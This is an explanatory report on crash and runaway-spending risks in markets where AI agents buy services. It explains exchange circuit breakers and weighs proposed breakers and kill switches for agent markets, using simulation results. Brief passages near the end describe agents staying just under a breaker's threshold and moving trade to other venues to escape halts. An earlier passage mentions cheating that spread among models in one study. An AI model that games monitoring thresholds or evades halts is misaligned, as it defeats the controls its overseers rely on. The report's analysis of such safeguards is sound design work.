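Runaway spending could start if an update to a widely used AI model made buyers' agents reject every Japanese translation as faulty and order another. If buyers paid in advance, a firm with a monthly limit of $60 would lose it all on ten $6 orders, and 1,000 such firms would lose $60,000. Under the escrow rules of ERC-8183, the buyers would get their money back, but the sellers would have done 10,000 translations without pay. If each job cost them $4, they would lose $40,000. Either way, the agents would act alike because of one shared fault, and the loss would involve no feedback through prices.

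Feedback can play a part when a service runs out of capacity. Suppose a data service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If it fails for one minute, 48,000 requests go unanswered. If the agents simply wait, the recovered service can answer 200 extra requests a second and clear the backlog in four minutes.

Suppose each agent repeats its request every ten seconds until it gets an answer, and the service processes every repeat. An agent that waits a minute sends about six requests instead of one. With 800 new customers a second, that comes to 4,800 requests a second, nearly five times what the service can handle. The queue keeps growing even though the original fault is gone. A higher price might drive some buyers away, but the posted price stays at one cent, so demand doesn't fall until the agents slow down or their budgets run out.

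In a long chain of AI suppliers, one failure can make the job fail. If ten agents each complete their part of a job 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 90% of the time (0.99^10). The buyer may not know that most of these agents exist.

Shared suppliers are more dangerous than long chains. If 200 translation agents are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, a buyer can nearly always find another translator. But if they all rely on the same AI model from a provider that is down 1% of the time, all 200 are unavailable at once for more than three and a half days a year. A buyer couldn't tell from 200 listings in a registry that the agents share a provider.

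Payments are a real example of such dependence. One facilitator submitted most of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted. If it had stopped, most of the trade would have stopped too, unless the agents could switch to another facilitator. The Bank of England's concern about common providers applies here as much as to banks, although the sums are far smaller.

### Stronger agents in the same markets

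One reply is that the risk of a crash shouldn't be judged by today's volumes and models. Companies are building registries, payment systems and rules now, and much stronger agents may later use them with far more money. A weakness that costs a few dollars today could become expensive to remove once thousands of businesses depend on the systems that contain it.

The reply is right that small volumes offer no lasting protection, though it is unclear how long volumes will stay small. Independent x402 trade would have to double nearly 16 times to grow from $72,000 a day to $4.1 billion, the size of the 2010 sell order. At one doubling every three months, this would take about four years, but the published counts do not show such steady growth. A market for services could also reach that size without containing any assets for frightened owners to sell.

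Stronger models would also behave differently as agents, and some of the evidence is encouraging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the reversed colours, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed, and GPT-4o kept prices much closer to value than GPT-3.5 did. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted the cheating that spread among other models, though Vaid notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did.

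Ross and colleagues warn that more capable models can make the whole market riskier because their remaining errors are more alike. In their formula, the risk that remains however many agents trade is ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between agents' errors and σ² is the variance of each agent's errors. If better models halve σ², this risk rises only if ρ more than doubles. They found that ρ rises with capability but do not show that it rises enough to outweigh the smaller errors. In their false-news test, the most capable of the three models did worst, which supports the warning, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

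Better judgement in each agent would not remove every shared risk. Agents can't reliably detect a false report if all their sources repeat it, and they can't use a provider that is down, however intelligent they are. Each principal also has a reason to choose the best model available, even if the market would be safer if principals used a wider variety of models.

Three changes in the markets would be the clearest signs of danger. If agents begin to trade contracts for future computing time, a buyer can lose money when the price falls and may want to sell before others do. If agents can hold such contracts on credit, falling prices can force them to sell. And if many agents have mandates to sell at the same published price, they share a trigger, like the stop-loss orders of 2010. A market for services with all three features would have most of the conditions for a flash crash, even if its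 agents were no more capable than today's.

Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee has called for safeguards to develop alongside the authority that firms give their agents. For service markets, that means limits on spending, repeated requests and dependence on one provider are more urgent than protection against falling prices. Agents that trade shares or cryptocurrency already need that protection, because those markets are known to crash.

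## How circuit breakers work on exchanges, and how well

Exchanges where AI agents trade shares have been adding safeguards against crashes since the 1980s. A circuit breaker trips when a measured quantity, such as the fall in a share index, crosses a threshold. Exchanges and trading firms also have controls that stop a single participant, undo trades afterwards or change how the market handles orders throughout the day. These safeguards react to different events and stop different things, though people often call them all circuit breakers.

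| Safeguard | What trips it | What stops | How trading restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | A share index falls by a set percentage in a day | All shares, for 15 minutes or more | Each share's listing exchange holds an auction |
| Price band | Orders stay stuck at the edge of a share's permitted range | That share, for at least five minutes | The listing exchange holds an auction |
| Pause of a few seconds | A futures price is about to jump too far | That contract | The exchange's software reopens it |
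| Korean "sidecar" | Index futures move 5% or more for a minute | Program trading, for five minutes | The restriction expires |
| Pre-trade limit | An order is too large or its price is too far off | That order | The firm corrects the order or changes the limit |
| Kill switch | A person decides, or a firm breaches a limit | One participant's orders | The firm finds the fault and reconnects |
| Trade cancellation | Somebody reports a trade at an absurd price | Nothing, since the trade has already happened | Not needed |
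| Delay or batch auction | Nothing, since it always applies | Nothing | Not needed |

### Halting the whole market

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The present rules compare the S&P 500 with its previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm stops trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% levels can each stop the market only once a day, so if the market reopens after a 7% fall and keeps falling, trading does not halt again until the index is down 13%.

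Trading in each share restarts through an auction on its primary listing exchange, where the company listed it. On the New York Stock Exchange, a firm called a designated market maker runs the auction and can do so by hand if the orders are badly out of balance. Its sister exchanges, NYSE Arca and NYSE American, use software. If the software finds no price within preset limits, it widens the limits and tries again five minutes later.

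South Korea's exchange has similar thresholds of 8%, 15% and 20%. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), reaching either of the two lower thresholds halts trading for 20 minutes, after which the exchange spends ten minutes collecting orders for a single-price auction.

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts how American regulators have had to correct their circuit-breaker thresholds several times. The 1988 rules halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, but that too was only 4.5% when it first stopped the market, in October 1997. The following year the SEC approved percentage triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%, partly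 out of concern that early halts might spark panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. Those triggers were too high for the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the market fell 9% without triggering a halt. The present levels date from 2012.

### A $50 share meets its price band

The 2010 crash also led to price bands for individual shares, which American exchanges run under a scheme called limit up-limit down (LULD). According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), each share has a reference price, the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. A large company's share priced above $3 may trade up to 5% above or below the reference price. Most smaller companies' shares have a 10% band.

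Take a large company's share with a reference price of $50:

1. It may trade between $47.50 and $52.50.
2. A heavy seller uses up all the offers to buy at $47.50 or more. The best remaining buyer offers $47.30, which is outside the band, so no exchange may trade at that price. The cheapest seller asks $47.50, exactly on the band, and this starts a 15-second "limit state".
3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $47.50 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading carries on.
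4. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a pause of five minutes, which binds every other American exchange too. Traders can still send and cancel orders for the reopening.
5. The listing exchange then tries to hold an auction, in which all trades take place at one price. A rule filing on GovInfo describes how an electronic exchange limits that price. The upper limit is the old upper band, $52.50. The lower limit is 5% below the band that the share hit, or about $45.12.
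6. If there are still too many sellers at $45.12, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the limit to about $42.75. It repeats this until the auction succeeds.
7. Suppose the auction price is $46.20. Ordinary trading resumes, with new bands at $43.89 and $48.51.

If the pause falls in the last ten minutes of the trading day, the exchange goes to its closing procedure without reopening first, according to the LULD Plan website.

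Most limit states end without a pause. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states, so buyers usually turn up, or sellers back off, within 15 seconds. Pauses averaged 43 a day across the whole market, but fewer than one every two days among the roughly 1,000 largest companies.

The bands catch sudden price moves better than gradual ones. The reference price lags the market by a few minutes, so a share that lost 1% every minute would stay only about 3% below the reference price. In an hour, the share could fall from $50 to about $27 without touching a band.

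American exchanges plan to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, under looser rules. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) bases the overnight price bands on two reference prices: the official close and the last ordinary trade before 7:45 pm. The lower band will be 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $50 and then trades at $48 in the evening, it may trade between $38.40 and $60 overnight. Trading will not pause automatically when the price hits a band. The listing exchange may halt trading in the share, but the halt will then last for the rest of the night.

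### Stopping programs, firms and single orders

The shortest pauses last seconds. Futures exchanges use them when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price too far at once, as in the five-second pause of 6 May 2010. The exchange's software starts and ends these pauses automatically.

South Korea's sidecar is unusual because it suspends program trading while people can keep trading. Program trading here means automated orders for baskets of shares, so the sidecar does not stop all trading by software. *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the sidecar suspended program trading for five minutes from 10:04 am on 30 October 2026, after index futures had been down at least 5% for a minute.

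Brokers have safeguards too. In the United States, they must check each order before it reaches an exchange, and reject it if it would take a customer past a preset credit limit or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker, not the customer, must control these checks. They work only if the broker has connected them to the orders, which Knight Capital had not done.

A kill switch goes further and cancels all of a participant's waiting orders. European Union rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have one, and exchanges must be able to cancel a member's orders in the same way. Others can keep trading. But the firm still holds what it has already bought. If the firm is a market maker, the switch also removes its offers to buy and sell from the order book, and may leave it holding shares without the futures that protected it against a fall. Using a kill switch during a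 crash could therefore worsen the shortage of buyers.

Exchanges cancel trades only as a last resort. After someone complains about a trade, exchange officials compare its price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the trouble began. Exchanges need to do this less often now that price bands prevent most absurd trades during the day. The risk of cancellation gives traders a reason not to buy in a crash, when buyers are most needed. Suppose a trader buys a $50 share for $19 and sells it elsewhere for $30. If the exchange cancels the purchase, the trader has sold a share they don't own and may have to buy one back at $50. In 2010 the exchanges chose the 60% cut-off only after the crash, so nobody who bought that afternoon could have known which trades would stand.

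### Taking away the reward for speed

On most exchanges, a computer processes orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so a trader can profit from being first by a millionth of a second. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that this is a design flaw and that exchanges should hold frequent batch auctions instead.

Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01, and news then raises their value to $10.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer at the same moment that nine other fast traders send orders to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the market maker is too late nine times out of ten, and each loss costs it $40. It covers these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay more to trade. All ten firms also have to keep spending on speed.

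In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then fills them all at one price. The market maker usually has time to cancel its order after news arrives. If it doesn't, the nine rivals have to outbid one another, which pushes the price up to about $10.05, so the market maker loses little. A trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than the rest benefits only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the auction closes, which happens 0.1% of the time.

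Budish, Cramton and Shim supported the argument with data on the E-mini in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When one price moved, the other briefly lagged, and fast traders could profit from the gap. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from each one hardly changed. Years of spending on faster connections had changed which traders earned that profit.

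The main objection to batch auctions is that they may not survive alongside exchanges that trade continuously. An investor who wants to trade now at a known price will go to a continuous exchange, and prices there can move while an auction is collecting orders. An exchange that switches alone could lose its customers. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, which gives them another reason not to switch. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had held auctions every five seconds, changed to continuous trading in March 2020. A milder design is a short delay, such as the one used by the American exchange IEX. It holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second, during which its own system can update some waiting orders so that fast traders can't trade against them at outdated prices.

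Both designs might make market makers more willing to stay in the market, since they would lose less to faster rivals. But neither creates buyers, so if someone puts $4.1 billion of futures up for sale when traders are nervous, the price will be low in a batch auction too.

### Four halts in March 2020

The 7% trigger first stopped the American market on 9 March 2020, during the panic over COVID-19, and did so again on 12, 16 and 18 March. The halts worked mechanically. Each time, more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. A few markets were slow to react. According to the SEC, options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

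It is much less clear whether the halts calmed traders. The index fell further after all four, and its lows for the day were between 8% and 12.2% down. The New York Stock Exchange argued that prices became steadier after the halts, citing a study by a working group of exchanges and industry advisers. The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the four came so soon after the opening (one second after it on 16 March) that there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with. Prices are also normally most volatile early in the day, so they would probably have become steadier without a halt.

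We can't know what would have happened on those days without the circuit breaker. Halts are rare and happen only in panics, so even a useful one will tend to come before further falls. South Korea has produced more cases, but they are hard to interpret for the same reason. Its sidecar had tripped 43 times on the main market in 2026 by 30 July, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that industry officials doubt the sidecar works, since prices often kept plunging until the full circuit breaker tripped. But the full breaker had tripped only eight times that year, counting the halt on 29 July described in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), so most sidecars did not end in a halt. This doesn't prove that the sidecar works, because it also trips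 when prices rise sharply and many of the falls might have ended anyway.

### When a thousand pauses got in the way

The worst day for the American price bands was Monday 24 August 2015. After heavy losses in China, so many people wanted to sell at the opening that trading in many New York shares started late. There were almost 1,300 pauses that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. They affected 471 shares and funds, and most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds.

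An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and its price normally stays close to their value because trading firms profit from any difference. If a fund costs $95 and its shares are worth $100, a firm buys the fund and sells the shares. To do this safely, the firm needs to know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them at once. On 24 August it often could do neither, because some of the shares had not started trading and trading in others was paused. Firms protected themselves by bidding very low prices for the funds or not bidding at all. A large fund that holds the S&P 500 fell 26% at one point, while the index was down about 5%.

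The pauses then slowed the recovery. A fund that had fallen 26% for no good reason had to rise by about 35% to get back, but each time it reopened and rose a small part of the way, it hit the upper band and paused again. The reopening rules made matters worse. NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* explains that if the listing exchange could not hold its auction within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading without one.

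Each pause followed its rule correctly for one share or fund, but the rules did not account for how a fund's price depends on the prices of hundreds of shares. Exchanges have since changed the rules. A pause now lasts until the listing exchange has reopened the share, according to an order in the Federal Register (2017). The auction limits also widen in steps, as in the example of the $50 share, so that the first price after a pause can be further from the last price before it.

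### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a circuit breaker to halt trading may rush to sell before it does, and their sales may push the price down far enough to trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, 1994) explains how the fear of a halt can cause one. Traders who have a lot to sell prefer to spread their sales out, because this gives buyers time to return and keeps the price up. The risk of a halt makes waiting more dangerous. Suppose an index is down 5.5%, a 7% fall triggers a halt, and several funds must sell before the close. Each half of their sales would lower the index by one percentage point. If they sell half now, the index will be down 6.5% and may recover before they sell the rest. If they sell everything now because they fear being locked out, it will be down 7.5% and trading will stop.

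*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In its model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy more shares. They can't sell during a halt, however bad the news, so they have to reduce their holdings beforehand. Prices therefore fall faster and swing more as they near the level that triggers a halt.

China seemed to provide an example. From the start of 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended the day. Both limits tripped on Monday 4 January, the first trading day. On Thursday 7 January, the index was down 5% by 9:42 am. Trading resumed at 9:57 and was over for the day by 9:59. Regulators withdrew the rule that evening, after four trading days.

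The two triggers were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The SEC notes that this evidence led an advisory subcommittee to suggest raising the lowest American trigger from 7% to 10%. But Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week, as the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January the index fell about 5% again, this time without a circuit breaker, and did not go on to 7%. This fits the magnet effect, though a single day is very little evidence.

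Studies of other markets disagree:

- Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) examined the American halts of October 1997 and reported signs that traders hurried to trade as a halt came nearer. That day the market had reopened after the first halt and fallen straight to the second trigger.
- Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where no share could move more than 7% in a day. They found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but only weak evidence of this at the lower one. The effect was therefore clearest among buyers, whereas the theory is mostly about frightened sellers.
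- Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that hit its limit went into a five-minute auction.
- The working group on March 2020 also found none. It pointed out that the index fell past 7% and then stopped at various levels short of 13%, so neither trigger seemed to attract it.

The working group's argument is weak because it relies on where prices ended up, while the magnet effect is about how fast people sell just before a halt. On most of those days there was almost no trading before the halt to examine. The Spanish result is more useful. A trader there who missed the chance to sell had to wait only five minutes, while a trader in Shanghai could be locked out for the rest of the day. The effect probably depends on how long people expect to be locked out and how close the next trigger is. That would favour short pauses with a reliable reopening.

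### What a halt needs

All of these halts need someone with the power to stop trading. American exchanges can stop together because there are few of them, regulators require them to obey the same signal, and their staff stay on a shared conference call before and during a market-wide halt. Even so, some options kept trading in March 2020. No one could stop trading across the cryptocurrency exchanges in October 2025. If only one exchange had stopped, its customers could not have sold there, but the price would have kept falling elsewhere.

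A halt also needs an agreed reference price, such as the price that a 5% band is measured from. Recent trades make this easy to set for a busy share, but it is harder when trading is thin or has not started. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 index still used Friday's prices for shares that had not opened, so it showed a fall of about 5% while the biggest fund that follows it was down almost 8%. The market-wide halt depends on the index, so it did not trip.

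Finally, traders have to be able to respond during the pause. A notice in the Federal Register (2011) says that American market-wide halts exist to give people a chance to notice and respond to a large price move, not to stop prices from reaching a new level. In 15 minutes, a fund manager can read the news, phone a colleague and decide that a share is cheap. The pause of 6 May 2010 lasted five seconds, which is too short for that, so if it helped, it was because traders who were already watching, or their programs, sent new offers to buy. Overnight, there may be too few buyers awake for an auction to find a sensible price, so the SEC accepted that a share halted then should stay halted until a later session, when more people are likely to be trading.

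## Circuit breakers for markets of AI agents

An exchange halts trading when a price falls too far. Most markets for agents' services have no common price, and often nobody has the authority to halt all trading in them. Proposals for circuit breakers in these markets therefore rely on other measurements.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) list circuit breakers among 27 safeguards for a large economy of AI agents. They suggest a breaker could trip when agents suddenly trade with one another much more often, when one group of agents seizes an abnormal share of a resource, or when agents create new tools unusually fast. At first, the system might charge more per transaction or limit the rate of requests, either for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically trigger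 an analysis of the anomaly, and normal trading would resume after someone had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

The proposal gives no numerical thresholds and reports no tests. It also assumes a purpose-built market behind controlled gateways and a permanent identity for every agent, tied to a verified legal owner, both of which today's x402 trade lacks.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends similar tiers. One of its examples is an energy or insurance market in which many customers use shopping agents. One seller cuts its price slightly, and thousands of agents switch to it. The seller then raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which does the same. A breaker could measure how many customers are switching at once across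 marketplaces, and slow or pause the switching.

In *Agents of change*, a speech of 30 June, Breeden (2026) thought it unrealistic for a person to check every agent action. Breeden asked whether financial markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Breeden suggested that the Bank of England's joint simulations with other central banks could explore the question, although BIS's published aims for Project Logos do not mention testing halts. The speech's discussion of shopping and payments by agents dealt with consent, disputes and liability rather than halts.

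### What companies have built

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public example of a circuit breaker that halts a whole market of AI agents. Companies do sell controls that stop one owner's agents, but these are kill switches, even when the seller calls them circuit breakers.

PolicyLayer's *What is an x402 Circuit Breaker?* describes the company's circuit breaker for x402 payments, which pauses all of an agent's payments after ten consecutive violations of the owner's payment policy. For example, if the policy allows one cent for a weather forecast and a faulty server charges two cents, the software stops the agent from retrying after ten attempts. But ten worthless purchases at an allowed price don't violate the policy, so they would not trigger the pause.

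Other products stop agents inside a business. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports on a kill switch for security staff and says Microsoft and Cisco are building their own safeguards. Nvidia has put a similar control deeper in the computing infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Gives Banks a New Way to Stop AI Agents* (2026). But Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

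### An automatic freeze in a simulated stock market

The most relevant test so far used a simulated stock market rather than a market for services. Wang and Saxena added a rule that freezes the AI agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall in price. The rule takes effect when the price drops within 60 seconds by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute movement, without waiting for a language model to respond. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents that trade the way a DeepSeek model does.

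| | After a fake headline | In a crash that starts outside the agents |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, American exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did worse because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average used to set its price band fell along with the price.

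In the simulation, the freeze did not trap investors in a share whose price should fall, though a freeze could in principle do so. When the share's true value dropped by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price a further 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. With the freeze and a loss limit for each agent, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

These results depend on some investors being able to trade during the freeze. The rule stopped only the AI agents, while simulated investors who knew the true value kept buying, so it resembles South Korea's sidecar more than a market-wide halt. In a market made up entirely of AI agents, a freeze would stop the buyers too, so the price would stop falling but could not recover until trading resumed.

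### What to measure without a common price

The number of deals per minute is the easiest measure to track, but it is also easy to inflate. In June, one pair of wallets added about 395,000 x402 payments a day, enough to nearly quadruple the usual total on Base. A breaker set at three times the usual daily count would have stopped everyone's trade because of those two wallets. Someone who wanted to shut the market could do the same on purpose and get most of the money back.

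Counting only deals between independent parties would help. But that means working out which wallets belong together, which is slow and sometimes wrong.

The share of rejected work is a better sign of a fault. In the earlier example of an update that makes buyers' agents reject every Japanese translation, the number of deals might rise only gradually, while the share of rejected jobs would jump to 100%. A venue with escrow can detect this, but a payment facilitator cannot because, as *A402* (2026) points out, it submits payments without verifying that the seller has done the work. Rejections arrive late, however, since somebody has to check the work first.

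Resources that run out are easier to monitor. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a fixed daily allowance of requests to a service. Each agent uses it freely, and by noon none of them can work. A breaker could slow all of them if they have used, say, half the allowance by 9 am. If the agents belong to different owners, one owner can hide a large share of the use by spreading it across many wallets, so measuring each owner's share requires reliable identities.

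Some products have a price that a circuit breaker can use. For example, a venue could compare a seller's price for an hour of computing time on a standard chip with that seller's price the day before, and pause sales of that one product if the price rose tenfold. For most services, a venue would probably need two signs together, such as a jump in deals and a jump in rejections. Requiring both would reduce false alarms, but the breaker would trip later.

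### The faulty fleet with a breaker

The fleet described earlier makes 40 deals a second and loses $0.50 on each, and its rate doubles every minute. It loses $1.77 million before a person stops it after ten minutes. Suppose that 40 deals a second was also its normal rate before the fault, and that a breaker stops it at four times that rate:

1. After *t* minutes, the fleet makes 40 × 2^*t* deals a second.
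2. It reaches 160 a second when 2^*t* = 4, which is after two minutes.
3. By then it has lost $1,200 × (4 − 1) ÷ ln 2, or about $5,200.

The loss is about $1,700 with a threshold of twice the normal rate and about $12,100 with a threshold of eight times the normal rate. A real breaker would have to average over some period to avoid tripping on a single busy second. If it used the average of the previous minute, it would trip after about two and a half minutes, and the loss would be about $7,900.

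The breaker can also trip when nothing is wrong. Suppose a government publishes new battery rules in Japanese, and the fleet's customers all want translations of the pages that affect them. Demand jumps to 200 purchases a second for 15 minutes, and every purchase is worth making. If each deal would have left the buyer and seller better off by 10 cents in total, a 15-minute halt prevents 180,000 deals and costs them $18,000. The cost would be lower if most customers came back later, and higher if some had a deadline that morning.

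On these figures, the breaker is worth having if there are fewer than about 98 false halts for every real fault. If the fleet instead consists of 1,000 agents with $50 each, the fault can cost at most $50,000. The breaker then saves only about $44,800, and three false halts would cancel that out.

The breaker could cap the fleet at 160 deals a second, rather than stop it, until a person has looked. In the genuine surge, this blocks 40 deals a second and costs $3,600 instead of $18,000. In the real fault, the fleet goes on losing $4,800 a minute for another eight minutes, bringing the total loss to about $43,600 instead of $5,200. A venue could therefore respond in tiers, slowing the fleet first and stopping it only if a quick check shows that the purchases are worthless.

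### Evidence on thresholds

The freeze in the simulated stock market also caused false alarms. Wang and Saxena found that in an hour without any shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. The Gemini agents triggered more halts because they bought whenever the price dipped, which moved it more. At ten minutes a halt, they would be frozen for roughly 24 minutes of a calm hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and still prevented most of the damage from shocks. The right threshold therefore depends on which models the agents use, and it may need to change when their owners switch models.

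*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tests a circuit breaker that suspends individual agents. The simulation estimates the probability that each deal is harmful, and the breaker suspends an agent for several rounds when the running average of its estimates passes a threshold.

| Threshold for freezing an agent | Average estimated harm per accepted deal | Total welfare |
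|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The strictest threshold cut welfare by about three-quarters and did not reduce harm. Aiersilan and Savitt consider 0.35 the best setting, but it cut welfare by a quarter and reduced harm only slightly. The agents mostly followed fixed scripts and could not improve their conduct to avoid a freeze, so a breaker might work better with agents that can.

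### Where to stop the trade

| Where | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's wallet | One owner's spending | Everyone else's trade |
| The registry | Introductions to new customers | Trade between agents that already have each other's addresses |
| The venue | New deals on that venue | Trade on other venues and directly between agents |
| The payment facilitator | Payments through it, on any venue | Payments through other facilitators, by card or by invoice |
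| The model provider | Every agent that uses the model, along with unrelated work | Agents that use other models |

The best place for a circuit breaker is usually the narrowest one that contains the fault. If the fault is in one owner's fleet, blocking the fleet's wallets stops it without disturbing anyone else. If the fault comes from an update to a shared model, the wallets belong to thousands of owners, and a venue may not know which agents use that model. The model provider is then in the best position to act, but it should withdraw the update instead of cutting off the model, because a hospital may also be using the model to answer patients' questions.

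Whether anyone can call a wider halt depends on how the market is organised. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that all belong to one organisation, those from several organisations under agreed rules, and those in open environments with no common authority. A company can stop all its own agents, and the operator of a marketplace such as OKX AI could write a halt into its terms. But x402 trade across the web is an open environment. The facilitator that submitted nearly two-thirds of the payments on Base comes closest to being able to halt trade there, but sellers could move to another one.

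Stopping one owner's agents on every venue would require a shared way to identify them. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a new framework that would cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

### Half-finished work

Suppose a venue halts trading while the translation agent is halfway through the 40-page report, with the buyer's $6 in escrow. If the halt outlasts the deadline, ERC-8183 would let the buyer reclaim the money, leaving the translator unpaid through no fault of its own. The venue should therefore pause deadlines whenever it halts trading. It should also let agents finish jobs they have already accepted, unless those jobs are part of the problem that caused the halt.

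An x402 buyer pays before the server delivers. If the server's model provider cuts off the server after the buyer pays but before it delivers, the buyer gets nothing. A facilitator can avoid this by refusing only new payments, since the server can still deliver what buyers have already paid for.

Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has handed to others. If the research agent halts, the translator it hired may go on working and paying a glossary service. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every task agents delegate, so that a halt can reach the whole chain. Today's registries and payment records don't provide this tracking.

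Agents that hold shares or cryptocurrency need a different rule, because "stop" could mean either "stop trading" or "sell everything". Wang and Saxena compared the two in simulations. When agents automatically sold their shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own loss limits. When agents stopped trading at the same loss, the average fall never exceeded 9.2%, the same as the largest shock caused without any agents.

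### Who restarts the market, and on what evidence

An exchange can reopen at a set time because an auction sets a new price, but a 15-minute wait doesn't repair the faulty fleet. If the fleet restarted automatically at its normal rate, it would trip the breaker again two minutes later. This would happen about three and a half times an hour and lose about $18,000 an hour. One automatic restart is reasonable, in case the cause was a brief surge, but after a second halt a person should decide whether to restart the fleet.

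That person needs evidence about the cause. Checking 20 recent purchases would probably provide it, since all of them would be worthless in the fault and nearly all would be sound in the surge. If the fault is the cause, the owner can remove it and reconnect a few agents before the rest.

An owner can judge when its own fleet is ready to resume trading. A venue earns commission, so it has a reason to reopen too early. Tomašev and colleagues propose several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene in agent markets, but none exist for today's venues.

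Letting all agents back in at once after a halt can cause a second failure. The data service in an earlier example receives 800 requests a second and can answer 1,000. After a 15-minute halt, 720,000 requests are waiting, and clearing them with the spare capacity takes an hour, even if no agent repeats its request. The operator should let agents back in groups.

A circuit breaker can also fail by never letting trade resume. In one of Aiersilan and Savitt's scenarios, half the agents were hostile. After an early period of exploitation, the safeguards shut out so many agents that no deals took place in any later round.

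### Trade that moves, and agents that learn the rule

When a venue halts trading, the agents that buy there can look for sellers elsewhere, since finding sellers is part of their job. A faulty fleet of agents might move its purchases to a competitor, and the venue that halted would lose commission. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements so that misaligned agents have no safe havens, but such agreements are a distant prospect.

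Halting trading on a single venue does more good in a market for services than in a cryptocurrency market. When one cryptocurrency exchange halts, its customers still lose money if the price keeps falling elsewhere. In a market for services, a bad purchase such as a worthless translation mainly harms its buyer, so each venue that halts protects its own customers. A spending limit in an agent's wallet also applies on every venue the agent uses.

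Agents or their operators may also learn the threshold and stay just under it. A dishonest operator that knew the limit was four times the normal rate could sell worthless pages at 3.9 times that rate and, on the fleet's figures, take about $281,000 an hour. In one of Aiersilan and Savitt's seven scenarios, agents were scripted to operate near the limits. This scenario produced the most welfare of the seven, but harm was above the baseline and no run met all the criteria for success. Because these agents followed a script, the result doesn't show that AI agents would learn to do this themselves.

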